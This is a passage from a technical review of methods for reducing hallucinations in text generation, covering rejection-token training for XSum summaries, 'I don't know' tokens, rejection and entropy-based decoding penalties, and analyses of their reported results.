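Truncation either keeps a difficult token's loss in full or drops it, while the rejection loss gives it a weight of $1-\rho$. At the optimum, this weight equals $\alpha/\ell$, so when $\alpha=1$, a token with an expected loss of 4 has a weight of one quarter.

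The more important difference for decoding is that a model trained with truncation has no output that marks a risky position, even though it has learned less from the noisy data. Cao and colleagues add that truncation can waste training data and encourage copying. When they trained BART with 70% truncation at the token level, the share of summaries that the DAE classifier accepted rose from 34.6% to 41.7%, but ROUGE-1 fell from 45.1 to 35.5 and the share of words not found in the article fell from 27.9% to 24.0%.

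Both methods fail if noisy references don't have high loss. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (Flores and Cohan, 2024) tested whether they do on five datasets, counting an entity as unsupported if it didn't appear in the source. After one pass of training, summaries with unsupported entities had slightly higher loss on average than those without, but the losses overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate the two groups.

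Entity tokens gave a clearer signal on most of the datasets. In plain-language summaries of medical reviews, unsupported entity tokens had an average loss of 1.59, compared with 0.33 for supported ones. On XSum, unsupported entity tokens had the lower average loss, at 0.95 compared with 1.35.

That result is worrying for a rejection method trained on XSum entities. It may be partly an artefact, because Flores and Cohan started from a BART model already trained on XSum, which could have learned many of the dataset's references. Still, the result suggests that rejection training is safer on a model that hasn't yet seen the noisy data.

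### A test on 835 entities

To check whether the model rejects the right things, Cao and colleagues used the test set of XEnt, which contains 240 BART summaries with 835 labelled entities. For each entity, they gave their model the article and the part of BART's summary before that entity, then recorded what the model generated next.

| Model's output | Supported (583 entities) | True but unsupported (118) | Non-factual (134) |
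|---|---|---|---|
| Same entity | 81.8% | 64.4% | 17.2% |
| Rejection marker | 13.0% | 25.4% | 77.6% |
| Description without the entity | 5.1% | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| Different entity, true | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Different entity, non-factual | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.7% |

"Factual" here means true of the world. In *Hallucinated but Factual!*, the annotators who built XEnt also labelled an entity non-factual if they could find nothing online to prove or disprove it.

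The model's rejection rate for non-factual entities (77.6%, with a margin of error of about seven points either way) is far above its rates for the two kinds of factual entity. But factual entities are much more common, so about half of all rejections fell on correct information. The model rejected about 104 non-factual entities and about 106 factual ones, of which 76 were supported and 30 were true but unsupported.

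Whether all 106 are mistakes depends on the goal. If a summary must be faithful, the model is right to reject a true but unsupported name, and about 64% of its rejections are justified. But it also misses more by that standard, because it rejects only 53% of the unsupported entities.

The gap between 25.4% and 77.6% fits the derivation. Neither kind of entity has support in the article, but a well-known person's first name is easy to predict from the surname, while the size of an unreported grant isn't. The rejection probability measures how predictable a token is, so support affects it only by making the token easier to predict.

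Doubling $\alpha$ to 2 lowers the rejection rate to 68.7% for non-factual entities and to 6.8% for factual ones. The model rejects about 12 fewer non-factual entities and about 58 fewer factual ones, and about two thirds of the entities it still rejects are non-factual. The formula for $\rho^*$ predicts fewer rejections at the higher $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$, the rejection marker becomes the most probable output once there are four equally likely alternatives, and with $\alpha=2$, once there are ten.

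The test leaves out intrinsic hallucinations, which are errors that misuse something in the article, because *Hallucinated but Factual!* discarded them from its experiments. A model may give these errors fairly high probability, for instance when it attaches a name from the article to the wrong event. The test also uses BART's prefixes, whereas a penalty during beam search would act on the new model's own prefixes.

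Cao and colleagues themselves raise another worry, that some references may be clean but difficult, for example when a good summary needs a total calculated from figures in the article. Such a token has high loss even though the source fully supports it, and the model might learn to reject it instead of learning the arithmetic. They leave open how often this happens. The loss doesn't separate these tokens from unsupported ones, since it depends on the article only through $\ell$, and some of the 76 rejected but supported entities could be of this kind.

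*REIN* (2026) similarly criticizes methods that teach language models to say "I don't know", arguing that the models abstain too often because the methods treat a slip in reasoning as missing knowledge. It proposes sampling several answers to each training question and rewarding abstention only if none of them is correct or nearly so. The same check could help with a total in a summary, but it requires a way to recognize a correct answer, and XSum's references are often unreliable for that.

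### Later "I don't know" tokens

Since 2022, most work on learned rejection has moved from summaries to factual questions, where the missing information is something the model never learned. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, add a token of that name to a pretrained language model and continue its training on general text. Whenever the model's top prediction is wrong, the loss moves part of the target from the correct token to the new one. The share it moves is

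$$u=\frac12\left(1-\frac{p(\text{correct token})}{\max_v p(v)}\right)$$

If the correct token has probability 0.1 and the top prediction has 0.4, the new token gets 0.375 of the target. When the top prediction is correct, the new token gets none of it, and an extra term penalizes any probability the model gives that token. Without such safeguards, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on "I don't know" everywhere, much like the image classifier with a very small $\alpha$.

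They tested the method on Mistral-7B, a language model from 2023. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 52.0% to 72.5%, and the model still answered 52.0% of all questions correctly. On PopQA, which asks about more obscure facts, the accuracy of attempted answers rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 35.5% to 20.5%. Refusing to answer below a confidence threshold led to a similar share of all PopQA questions answered correctly (20.6%), but only 64.6% of attempted answers were correct, so the learned token improved on the model's ordinary probabilities.

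Cohen and colleagues tested summarization only to check whether the training had harmed it. They ignored the new token during greedy decoding, and overlap with the references fell by 0.1 to 0.3 ROUGE points on three datasets. The training therefore did little harm to the summaries, but the test doesn't show whether the token could detect hallucinations in them. As a future improvement, they suggest limiting the loss to tokens such as named entities, which Cao and colleagues had already done.

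A new token also needs a sensible initial probability. In two of the smallest models that Cohen and colleagues trained, it started so low that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss enormous and training unstable. *Catch Your Breath* (2025), on language models that can pause for extra computation, avoids this by adjusting the outputs so that a "don't know" token starts with a prior probability of 0.9.

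The closest successor to the summarization method is Seal, introduced by Huang, Feng and colleagues in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2025). Both methods combine a rejection token learned during fine-tuning with a decoding penalty based on that token's probability. Huang and colleagues report fewer hallucinations on six question-answering datasets with three language models. The training differs in that, according to *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), Seal moves part of the target to the rejection token when the model's top prediction is wrong. This is closer to the method of Cohen and colleagues than to training a model to set its own rejection rate under a penalty $\alpha$ for rejecting.

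Other recent methods also focus on factual tokens, but without the extra class. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) uses annotations that mark poorly supported statements in the training answers. When the model is confident of a token in such a statement, an added loss lowers the token's probability, but only if the token would remain the model's first choice. This can reduce overconfidence, but like truncation, it gives the decoder no separate signal.

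*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* argues that rejecting token by token forces a trade-off between accuracy and refusal. Its method samples five answers to each training question and, if all five are wrong, adds an "I don't know" token after the reference answer. On one general question set, the trained model attached the token to 11.4% of its correct answers, compared with 50.2% for an earlier method that made a single yes-or-no judgement of whether the model knew each answer. When the model used the token, its answer was wrong 92.1% of the time, but about 70% of all its answers on that set were wrong. Because the token comes after the answer, it could help rerank finished candidates but would come too late to steer a beam search away from an invented detail.

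## Decoding with the rejection probability

Cao and colleagues turn the rejection probability $\rho_t$ into a decoding penalty $R(y)$ meant to steer the search away from wording that leads to a rejected detail.

### The averaged and maximum penalties

Their main penalty is an average over the summary:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\Bigl(\log\frac{1}{1-\rho_t}\Bigr)^{k}$$

With $k=1$, a step costs nothing when $\rho_t=0$, 0.69 when it is 0.5, 1.61 when it is 0.8 and 4.61 when it is 0.99. The alternative takes only the worst step:

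$$R_{\max}(y)=\max_{t}\Bigl(\log\frac{1}{1-\rho_t}\Bigr)^{k}$$

The exponent $k$ changes how much a single bad step matters compared with several doubtful ones. Raising $k$ above 1 increases penalties greater than 1, which correspond to rejection probabilities above about 0.63, and shrinks smaller ones. Cao and colleagues use $k=1$ in their experiments.

In a hypothetical example, two candidates have 18 tokens each. Candidate A has a log-probability of −9.0 and contains a made-up sum of money. Its rejection probability is 0.8 at that sum and zero at every other step. Candidate B is vaguer, with a log-probability of −9.3 and a rejection probability of 0.02 at every step. Without a penalty, A wins because it is about 1.35 times as probable.

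A's one bad step has a penalty of 1.61, which averages to only 0.089 over 18 steps. B's average penalty is 0.020. B overtakes A when $\lambda(0.089-0.020)>0.3$, so the penalty weight $\lambda$ has to exceed about 4.3. With the maximum penalty instead of the average, A's penalty stays at 1.61, and a weight of 0.19 is enough for B to overtake A.

| Penalty | A | B | B wins above $\lambda$ of about |
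|---|---|---|---|
| Average, $k=1$ | 0.089 | 0.020 | 4.3 |
| Average, $k=2$ | 0.144 | 0.0004 | 2.1 |
| Sum, $k=1$ | 1.61 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Maximum, $k=1$ | 1.61 | 0.020 | 0.19 |

### Rescaling, and whether the "average" is a sum

During decoding, as in the rejection loss, Cao and colleagues divide each ordinary token's probability by $1-\rho_t$. This looks like housekeeping, but it matters a lot. If $p_t$ is the raw probability of the chosen token and $q_t=p_t/(1-\rho_t)$ is the rescaled one, then

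$$\sum_t\log p_t=\sum_t\log q_t-\sum_t\log\frac{1}{1-\rho_t}$$

A decoder that skips the division therefore applies a summed penalty with a weight of 1, whatever $\lambda$ is. For an 18-token summary, this is equivalent to a weight of 18 on the average penalty, while the largest weight in the main experiments is 5. In the example, the raw scores would be −10.61 for A and −9.66 for B, so the decoder would choose B even with $\lambda=0$. A run at $\lambda=0$ is free of the penalty only if the decoder does the division, which is worth checking in any reimplementation.

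It is similarly unclear from both the paper and the notes to its code whether the average, which Cao and colleagues call the "sum regularizer", is really an average. The notes give a decoding command with a beam size of six, a rejection penalty of 2.0 and length normalization turned off. Cao and colleagues built the code on fairseq, a library from Facebook. The library's standard decoder, *sequence_generator.py*, adds up log-probabilities to get a candidate's running score, and divides a finished score by length only if normalization is on. A penalty subtracted from that running score at each step would therefore be a sum, unless the modified decoder averages it separately.

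The published results suggest that the main penalty is a sum rather than an average. For any one summary with $k=1$, the maximum is at least as large as the average and no larger than the sum. At the same $\lambda$, you would therefore expect the maximum penalty to change the output more than an average would and less than a sum would. The maximum penalty changed the output less than the main penalty did. At $\lambda=5$, the maximum penalty lowered ROUGE-1 from 45.1 to 43.9, while the main penalty lowered it to 41.4. The order was the same at weights of 1 and 3.

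This isn't proof, because a ranking depends on the differences between candidates, and candidates that share a risky prefix can have the same maximum. But an average with $\lambda=1$ would take only 0.09 from A's final score, which seems too little to explain the changes Cao and colleagues report at that weight. If the decoder did use a sum, the table row with a threshold of 0.24 applies.

Cao and colleagues found that the maximum penalty performed slightly worse and used the other penalty for their main results. Most of the difference probably comes from scale. With $\lambda=10$, the maximum penalty scored 30.0% on FactCC, 41.7% on DAE and 42.7 on ROUGE-1. With $\lambda=3$, the main penalty scored 30.4%, 42.3% and 42.5.

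### Results on XSum

The main experiment used BART-large with a beam size of six on 3,000 XSum test articles. In the table below, the FactCC and DAE columns give the share of summaries that each classifier labeled as supported by the article. The next column gives the share of entities that EntFA labeled as both hallucinated and non-factual, meaning not true in the real world. Novel bigrams are two-word sequences that don't occur in the article.

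| Method | FactCC | DAE | Non-factual entities | Novel bigrams | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, ordinary training | 22.8% | 34.6% | 17.2% | 74.5% | 45.1 |
| Truncation, 70% of summaries | 25.5% | 38.8% | 15.9% | 73.2% | 42.7 |
| Truncation, 70% of tokens | 27.2% | 41.7% | 19.9% | 71.3% | 35.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 24.0% | 40.8% | 7.5% | 74.1% | 43.0 |
| Rejection training, $\lambda=0$ | 26.1% | 39.1% | 13.5% | 75.6% | 45.1 |
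| Rejection training, $\lambda=1$ | 28.0% | 41.4% | 12.1% | 75.8% | 44.4 |
| Rejection training, $\lambda=2$ | 29.3% | 42.6% | 11.5% | 76.2% | 43.4 |
| Rejection training, $\lambda=3$ | 30.4% | 42.3% | 11.9% | 76.4% | 42.5 |
| Rejection training, $\lambda=5$ | 32.3% | 43.4% | 10.8% | 76.9% | 41.4 |

Cao and colleagues report gains at $\lambda=5$ of 41.7% on FactCC and 25.4% on DAE. These are relative increases, and the absolute increases are 9.5 and 8.8 percentage points. At this setting, FactCC still rejects 68% of the summaries and DAE rejects 57%, though neither classifier measures faithfulness exactly.

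Training alone accounts for about half of the DAE gain and a third of the FactCC gain, without lowering ROUGE-1. The penalty accounts for the rest of both gains and for the whole fall in ROUGE-1. The first unit of penalty weight gives the largest DAE gain per ROUGE-1 point lost, adding 2.3 points to DAE and lowering ROUGE-1 by 0.7. Raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 5 adds only 0.8 DAE points and lowers ROUGE-1 by another 2.0. With 3,000 articles, each DAE rate has a margin of error of nearly two points, so the differences among the three highest weights are too small to rank them by DAE. FactCC keeps rising by about a point for each unit of weight.

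Rejection training with no penalty does slightly better on both classifiers than dropping 70% of the summaries, and it keeps the 2.4 ROUGE points that truncation loses. Dropping 70% of the tokens gets a better DAE rate than rejection training alone, but with much lower ROUGE-1 and more copying. With the rejection penalty, novel bigrams rise from 75.6% to 76.9% as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 5, so its gains are unlikely to come from more copying.

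Reinforcement learning works better for entities. The version in the table, from *Hallucinated but Factual!*, penalizes the model during training for each entity judged to be a non-factual hallucination. It leaves 7.5% of entities non-factual, compared with 10.8% for the strongest rejection penalty. Cao and colleagues suspect that it does so well because EntFA was used both to supply its rewards and to measure the result. That objection is fair, but the improvement could still be real. At a similar ROUGE-1, the rejection method with $\lambda=2$ does better on FactCC (29.3% against 24.0%) and slightly better on DAE. The comparison is rough because Cao and colleagues took the reinforcement-learning figures from the earlier paper.

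### A gain that needs more than one beam

Cao and colleagues also compared their method with BART at beam sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With a single beam, the rejection method made almost as many errors as BART. Its error rates fell quickly as the beam grew, while BART's improved only slightly.

A prefix-level penalty can't change a greedy search, so the single-beam run effectively tests rejection training by itself. That run showed almost no benefit, which is hard to reconcile with the table, where training alone adds 4.5 points on DAE. The gain from training alone seems to depend on beam search as well.

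One possible reason is that training makes the model less sure of its top guess without changing what that guess is. In the invented grant example, "The university has been awarded" scored −1.0 and "The university has announced plans" scored −2.71. If rejection training cuts the probability of "£3.5m" after "awarded" from 0.30 to 0.10 but leaves it the likeliest next token, greedy search still writes the invented sum, because it has already chosen "awarded". With a beam of two, however, the score of "awarded £3.5m" drops from −2.20 to −3.30, and "announced plans" moves ahead of it even without a penalty. The rejection loss could well have this effect, because it gives less weight to entities that are hard for the model to predict.

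The other possibility is that the decoder doesn't rescale. The run at $\lambda=0$ would then include the hidden summed penalty, which also has no effect with one beam. Cao and colleagues state that they rescale, so this explanation requires their code to differ from their description. Under either explanation, it would be a mistake to expect the training gain to carry over to greedy decoding.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent advantage of training a large language model to abstain comes largely from better answers, not from better decisions about when to abstain. Rejection training might likewise help just by producing a better summarizer, but then errors should also fall with greedy search, and they hardly did.

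By contrast, training with Seal, the later question-answering method with a rejection token, did better than ordinary fine-tuning in 17 of 18 comparisons. Huang and colleagues tested both on three language models and six datasets, using greedy decoding throughout. With Llama-3-8B, for example, accuracy on the PopQA questions rose from 32.3% to 36.3%. This shows that a rejection token can help in training without any search, but it doesn't contradict the XSum result, because the training objective and the task both differ.

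Huang and colleagues then decoded with the averaged penalty, at $\lambda=1$ and a beam size of eight. All 18 results improved again, and PopQA accuracy with Llama-3-8B reached 38.9%. But they switched from greedy search to beam search and added the penalty in the same step, so we can't tell how much the penalty contributed. Testing a beam of eight with $\lambda=0$ would have separated the two effects. Their decoding formula also doesn't include rescaling. If the decoder used raw probabilities, the hidden summed penalty would have been stronger than the averaged one they added on purpose.

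*CLOSE* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison in image captioning. When LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model, used a beam of five ranked by probability alone instead of greedy search, the share of captions that mentioned an object missing from the picture rose from 50.0% to 53.8%. Pruning any beam in which a separate verifier detected a hallucinated object cut this rate by half, or by 87% at a stricter setting. But the captions lost 7.2% of the real objects at the first setting and 25.7% at the stricter one.

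Unlike a prefix-level penalty, the verifier also works with greedy decoding, because it can roll the text back and try again. At the milder setting, it rolled back 1,184 times with greedy search but only 101 times with beam search, where another candidate was usually available.

### Testing the explanation for the fall in ROUGE

Cao and colleagues rule out length as the cause of the fall in ROUGE-1, since the average summary stays at around eighteen words whatever the penalty weight. They suspect the cause is greater abstractiveness, because a summary with more new wording will match the reference less often.

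Their own numbers don't support this very well. With $\lambda=2$, 28.1% of the words in the summaries are absent from the article, exactly as with $\lambda=0$, yet ROUGE-1 is 1.7 points lower. The maximum penalty at $\lambda=5$ also leaves the share at 28.1% and lowers ROUGE-1 by 1.2 points. The results for novel bigrams are similar. Rejection training raises their share by 1.1 percentage points over ordinary BART without lowering ROUGE-1. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 5 adds only 1.3 points and lowers ROUGE-1 by 3.7.

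There is also no strong reason to expect the effect on XSum. Novelty compares a summary with the article, while ROUGE compares it with the reference, and XSum references contain many words that are not in the article.

In the Manchester example, which Cao and colleagues use to illustrate their explanation, the penalized summary overlaps more with the reference than BART's summary does, although they say the opposite. With the penalty, the model wrote "Details of a new cancer research centre at the University of Manchester" and added that these "have been revealed". BART's summary includes an invented £3.5m. Of the reference's 18 words, BART's 16-word summary matches seven and the penalized 15-word summary matches eight, giving ROUGE-1 scores of about 0.41 and 0.48. The penalized summary also shares five two-word sequences with the reference, while BART's shares four.

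A more likely cause is that the penalty changes what the summary is about, or removes correct details along with invented ones. This is plausible because the model rejected 13% of the entities that the article supported in the test on labelled entities.

In another published example, a hospital was joining a registry for twin-to-twin transfusion syndrome, a dangerous condition in which twins in the womb share blood unequally. BART placed the hospital in Swansea, although the reference places it in Bristol. The penalized summary described a new registry to help babies "born with a rare blood disorder". That phrase is a poor description of a condition that arises from a shared placenta. The summary omitted the wrong city, but also the hospital, the twins and the name of the syndrome, all of which are in the article.

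How often this happens is unknown. Cao and colleagues don't report how many supported details remain in the summaries at each penalty weight, a measurement that would test this explanation.

### What the human judges compared

For the human evaluation, Cao and colleagues set $\lambda=2$ and sampled 150 articles. Annotators read each article and two summaries in random order, then chose the more faithful summary or marked the two as equally factual or equally non-factual. Annotators were instructed to avoid outside knowledge beyond common sense, so "factual" here means supported by the article.

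| Rejection method compared with | Better | Worse | Equally factual | Equally non-factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 39.3% | 23.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Token-level truncation (50%) | 32.0% | 26.0% | 22.7% | 19.3% |

Against BART, this amounts to 59 wins and 35 losses. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The 48 wins and 39 losses against truncation are too close to show which method is better.

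Before the comparison, Cao and colleagues removed every pair of summaries that shared more than 70% of their words. This was a sensible way to save the annotators' time, but the percentages therefore describe only articles where the two methods produced clearly different summaries. Ties would probably be more common across all articles.

The judgements were also noisy. Three annotators labelled a shared set of 50 pairs, and their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.62 on pairs where all three picked a winner. Cao and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to pairs in which both summaries had errors, where some annotators chose the less bad one and others declared a tie.

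The study did not measure fluency. Its human judges compared summaries only on faithfulness, and their instructions did not mention grammar or natural wording. One guiding question asked whether a summary captured the article's important information, but the judges did not score this separately. They could therefore prefer a vague summary because it avoided a false detail, and awkward wording would not count against a summary.

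In one published example, the source article reports that a judge granted bail to a woman accused of murdering a child, provided that she stayed in hospital. BART's summary includes an invented two-year-old daughter and names a hospital that the article doesn't mention. The penalized summary avoids both errors, but states that the woman "has been remanded in custody after a judge granted her bail". This sentence is grammatical but contradicts both itself and the article. A check for invented entities would miss the error because the sentence contains no invented name or number.

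## Penalties based on the model's uncertainty

An entropy penalty needs no special training, unlike a rejection penalty, which needs a model trained with an extra class. Xiao and Wang introduced a step-by-step entropy penalty, which they called uncertainty-aware beam search, in 2021, a year before the rejection method.

Their argument splits the entropy into two sums. Let $\mathcal V_h$ be the set of tokens that would be hallucinations if they came next. Then

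$$H=-\sum_{v\notin\mathcal V_h}p(v)\log p(v)\;-\sum_{v\in\mathcal V_h}p(v)\log p(v)$$

Hallucinated tokens add almost nothing to the entropy if the model gives them almost no probability. High entropy may therefore mean that the model has given them some probability. But entropy is also high when several accurate wordings have similar probabilities, and it is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to a false one.

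### Spread within models and disagreement between them

Researchers often divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the data. If human writers continue the same prefix in different ways, more training won't make the next word predictable. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's weights, and it is high where the training data don't determine what the model should predict.

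Xiao and Wang estimate both with an ensemble of five models. Let $H_m$ be the entropy of model $m$'s prediction and $\bar p$ the average of all $M$ predictions. Then

$$u_{\text{al}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H_m,\qquad u_{\text{ep}}=H(\bar p)-u_{\text{al}}$$

The aleatoric part is the models' average entropy. The epistemic part is whatever entropy the averaging adds, which is zero if all the models predict the same thing. Their example has three models and three possible tokens:

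| Case | Predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models unsure | Each gives every token 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Each model sure of a different token | Each gives its own favourite 0.98 and the others 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

The average prediction is one third for every token in both cases, so total entropy can't tell them apart.

With $M$ models, the epistemic part, which measures their disagreement, cannot exceed $\ln M$, or 1.61 for five models, while the aleatoric part can be as large as the logarithm of the vocabulary size. This is one reason the weights differ so much. Xiao and Wang tried 10 to 80 for epistemic uncertainty and 0.1 to 4 for aleatoric. Separating the two also takes more compute, since five models have to process every prefix.

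### How well uncertainty tracks hallucination

Xiao and Wang first trained four image captioning systems on MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with human-written captions and labelled objects. They counted an object as hallucinated if the caption named it but the picture didn't contain it. In all four systems, the share of hallucinated objects rose with the entropy at the point where the system named the object.

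A manual check of 400 verbs per system found the same pattern. Between 0% and 3% of the verbs were wrong where entropy was at most 0.8, compared with 22% to 44% where it was above 4. The top figure is exactly 43.75%, or 7 in 16, so it could be based on as few as 16 verbs.

The correlations are weak, though, ranging from 0.27 to 0.36 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.13 to 0.30 for aleatoric uncertainty. Squaring the highest gives 0.13, so uncertainty accounts for at most 13% of the variation in whether an object is hallucinated. The correlations are low partly because hallucinations are rare. If 5.5% of objects are hallucinated, as in one of these systems, and uncertainty follows a bell curve, the correlation would be only about 0.49 even if every hallucinated object had higher uncertainty than every other object.

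Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested entropy on 5,000 images with six vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated object scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 50% is guessing. Entropy averaged 71.9%. Hallucinations tend to come late in a caption, so a word's position alone averaged 79.7%, without using the picture or the probabilities. Entropy also did worse on the newer models, scoring 66% to 69% on Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, compared with 73% to 83% on InstructBLIP and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5.

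In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) got only 38% for entropy, which is worse than guessing. They used just 50 images, so the larger study deserves more weight. But the results may not conflict. Chen and colleagues compared objects with other objects, whereas Zhao and colleagues seem to have ranked all the tokens in a caption, since only about 1.2% of theirs counted as hallucinated. An object's name may well be easier to predict than the words leading up to it. A decoding penalty adds up entropy over every token, so the test by Zhao and colleagues is more relevant here.

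### Image captions under the penalty

The table shows how the penalties affected one of the four captioning systems. The column of correct objects is approximate because it comes from multiplying the other figures.

| Penalty | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated | Correct objects | Generic captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,328 | 5.5% | 6,925 | 0% |
| Epistemic, $\lambda=20$ | 7,078 | 4.9% | 6,731 | 0.2% |
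| Epistemic, $\lambda=40$ | 6,912 | 4.2% | 6,622 | 1.5% |
| Epistemic, $\lambda=80$ | 6,493 | 3.6% | 6,259 | 4.6% |
| Aleatoric, $\lambda=1$ | 6,800 | 4.7% | 6,480 | 1.0% |
| Aleatoric, $\lambda=4$ | 4,349 | 4.1% | 4,171 | 28.4% |

The heaviest epistemic penalty removes about 170 hallucinated objects and about 670 correct ones, or about four correct objects for each hallucinated one. Dropping objects at random would remove 17 correct objects for each hallucinated one, so the penalty is selective but imprecise. The heaviest aleatoric penalty removes about 12 correct objects for each hallucinated one. An epistemic weight of 40 reaches almost the same hallucination rate as that aleatoric penalty and keeps 2,450 more correct objects.

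Much of the damage from the aleatoric penalty comes from stock sentences such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for", which are almost completely predictable after the first few words. A real description is less predictable because a man on a bench could also be called a person or a guy, and the bench could be described as wooden or in a park. Suppose the real caption has an average entropy of 1.5 per step and the stock sentence 0.2. Over nine steps the difference comes to 11.7, so with $\lambda=4$ the real caption loses about 47 more units of log-probability. Beam search can then choose the stock sentence even if it is far less probable. Models disagree little over ordinary word choices, so an epistemic penalty gives the stock sentence much less of an advantage. Xiao and Wang offer a similar explanation, that an aleatoric penalty favours low-entropy predictions whatever the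 data look like.

In all four systems, the epistemic penalty also gave the best combination of few hallucinated objects and high CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions. Raising the penalty's weight reduced both hallucination and CIDEr. In one published example, the unpenalized caption puts a vase of flowers on a table that isn't there. With an epistemic weight of 20, the caption omits the table and correctly adds that the flowers are white. In another example, "a wooden cutting board topped with lots of food" is unchanged at a weight of 20 but becomes "a cutting board that has a bunch on it" at 80. The new caption contains no wrong objects, but it is barely meaningful.

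### Table descriptions, with fluency rated

Xiao and Wang also tested the method on ToTTo, a dataset in which a system must describe highlighted cells of a Wikipedia table in one sentence. Human judges rated fluency directly, so this is one of the more useful experiments on how much a penalty reduces fluency.

Before adding any penalty, they sorted the system's sentences by average entropy. Judges found that 100% of the sentences in the lowest-entropy 5% were fluent and 99% were faithful. In the highest-entropy 5%, 46% were fluent and 41% were faithful. The two groups describe different tables, and an easy table leads to both low entropy and a good sentence. So although the gap looks very promising for a penalty, it doesn't show that choosing a lower-entropy sentence for a difficult table would improve the output.

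The test of the penalty used epistemic uncertainty from five models, and 100 outputs were judged at each penalty weight. The last column gives the share of sentences that covered less of the table than the human reference.

| $\lambda$ | BLEU | Fluent | Faithful | Less coverage than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.1 | 92% | 79% | 34% |
| 10 | 33.6 | 83% | 84% | 41% |
| 20 | 27.4 | 73% | 80% | 52% |

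At $\lambda=20$, fluency is 19 points lower than without a penalty, with a standard error of about 5 points and a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 29 points. Both this drop and the 18-point rise in sentences with less coverage are too large to be explained by chance. Faithfulness is one point higher, with an interval from −10 to +12, so there is no evidence of a gain.

At $\lambda=10$, the five-point gain in faithfulness could easily be noise too, with an interval from −6 to +16. Reliably detecting a real gain of that size would take more than 900 outputs per setting. The nine-point loss of fluency is borderline. Xiao and Wang conclude that a fairly small weight reduces hallucination but lowers BLEU and fluency. Their data support the losses much better than the reduction in hallucination.

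Two of their examples show that the penalty can remove both incorrect and correct details. Without a penalty, the system wrote that Janet Gaynor won an Academy Award "for his performance in janet gaynor". A weight of 10 removed this phrase and left a correct sentence. The other example is about an athlete called Barrows, who scored 164 points at the 2008 Summer Olympics. A weight of 20 kept his score but removed the correct mention of the Olympics.

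### Uncertain wording and missing facts

Suppose a model gives four continuations a probability of 0.25 each, with each continuation treated as a single token. If they are "died", "was killed", "passed away" and "lost his life", the model is uncertain only about wording. If they are £3.5m, £1.3m, £5m and £4.5m, it is uncertain about the amount. The entropy is $\ln4\approx1.39$ in both cases, so the penalty is the same.

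Measuring uncertainty over meanings would separate the two cases. Semantic entropy groups outputs that mean the same thing and computes the entropy over the groups, which is zero for the four ways of dying and 1.39 for the four sums. Semantic and token-level entropy can move in opposite directions. In *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025), a decoding method designed to bring out step-by-step reasoning raised semantic entropy in code generation by 29.4% while token-level entropy fell by 12.5%. A decoder has to write several outputs before it can group them, so using semantic entropy as a penalty at every step of beam search would take a lot of computation.

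The epistemic part of the uncertainty is less sensitive to wording. If all five models spread their probability evenly over the same four phrases, they don't disagree and the penalty is zero. But the penalty is also zero if they spread it evenly over the same four sums of money, even though they are then uncertain about a fact rather than the wording.

This could be a serious problem for news summaries. More training on XSum wouldn't let a model work out details that the articles lack, so its uncertainty about them is aleatoric by the definition above. Five models trained on XSum might all learn that an amount usually follows the mention of an award, and give similar, spread-out probabilities to the possible amounts. The Manchester grant would then resemble the case of three unsure models. An epistemic penalty would miss it, while an aleatoric penalty would catch it along with every harmless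 choice of words. Alternatively, each model might settle on a different amount, and an epistemic penalty would detect the disagreement. Xiao and Wang tested captions and tables but no summaries, so their results don't show which happens.

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the division doesn't fully fit interactive language models, and that decoding settings such as temperature change the probabilities that many uncertainty estimates are based on. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) proposes instead to distinguish ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge and the randomness of decoding, because each calls for a different remedy. For gaps in knowledge, it suggests retrieving more information, which a penalty can't do.

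### Confident errors

An entropy penalty has almost no effect on a mistake to which the model assigns a high probability. If a model assigns 0.95 to a wrong token and 0.05 to one alternative, the entropy is 0.20. If it assigns equal probability to all seven weekdays, the entropy is 1.95, so the penalty is about ten times as large as for the confident error. An ensemble may not help, because five models trained on the same data can learn the same mistake. Xiao and Wang acknowledge that a very confident model can still hallucinate.

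In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models are confident in wrong answers when answering trivia questions from memory. They selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them again after an irrelevant introduction, such as one from a child who wants help with a school project. The model now answered some of them incorrectly. To decide which of these errors were confident, they chose the confidence threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above the threshold, and many correct answers were below it.

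These errors are unlikely to be random. For Mistral-7B on one question set, the confident errors under two different introductions overlapped by 28%, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen errors. Instruction tuning made the problem worse. About 20% of the original Mistral's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, but after instruction tuning, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

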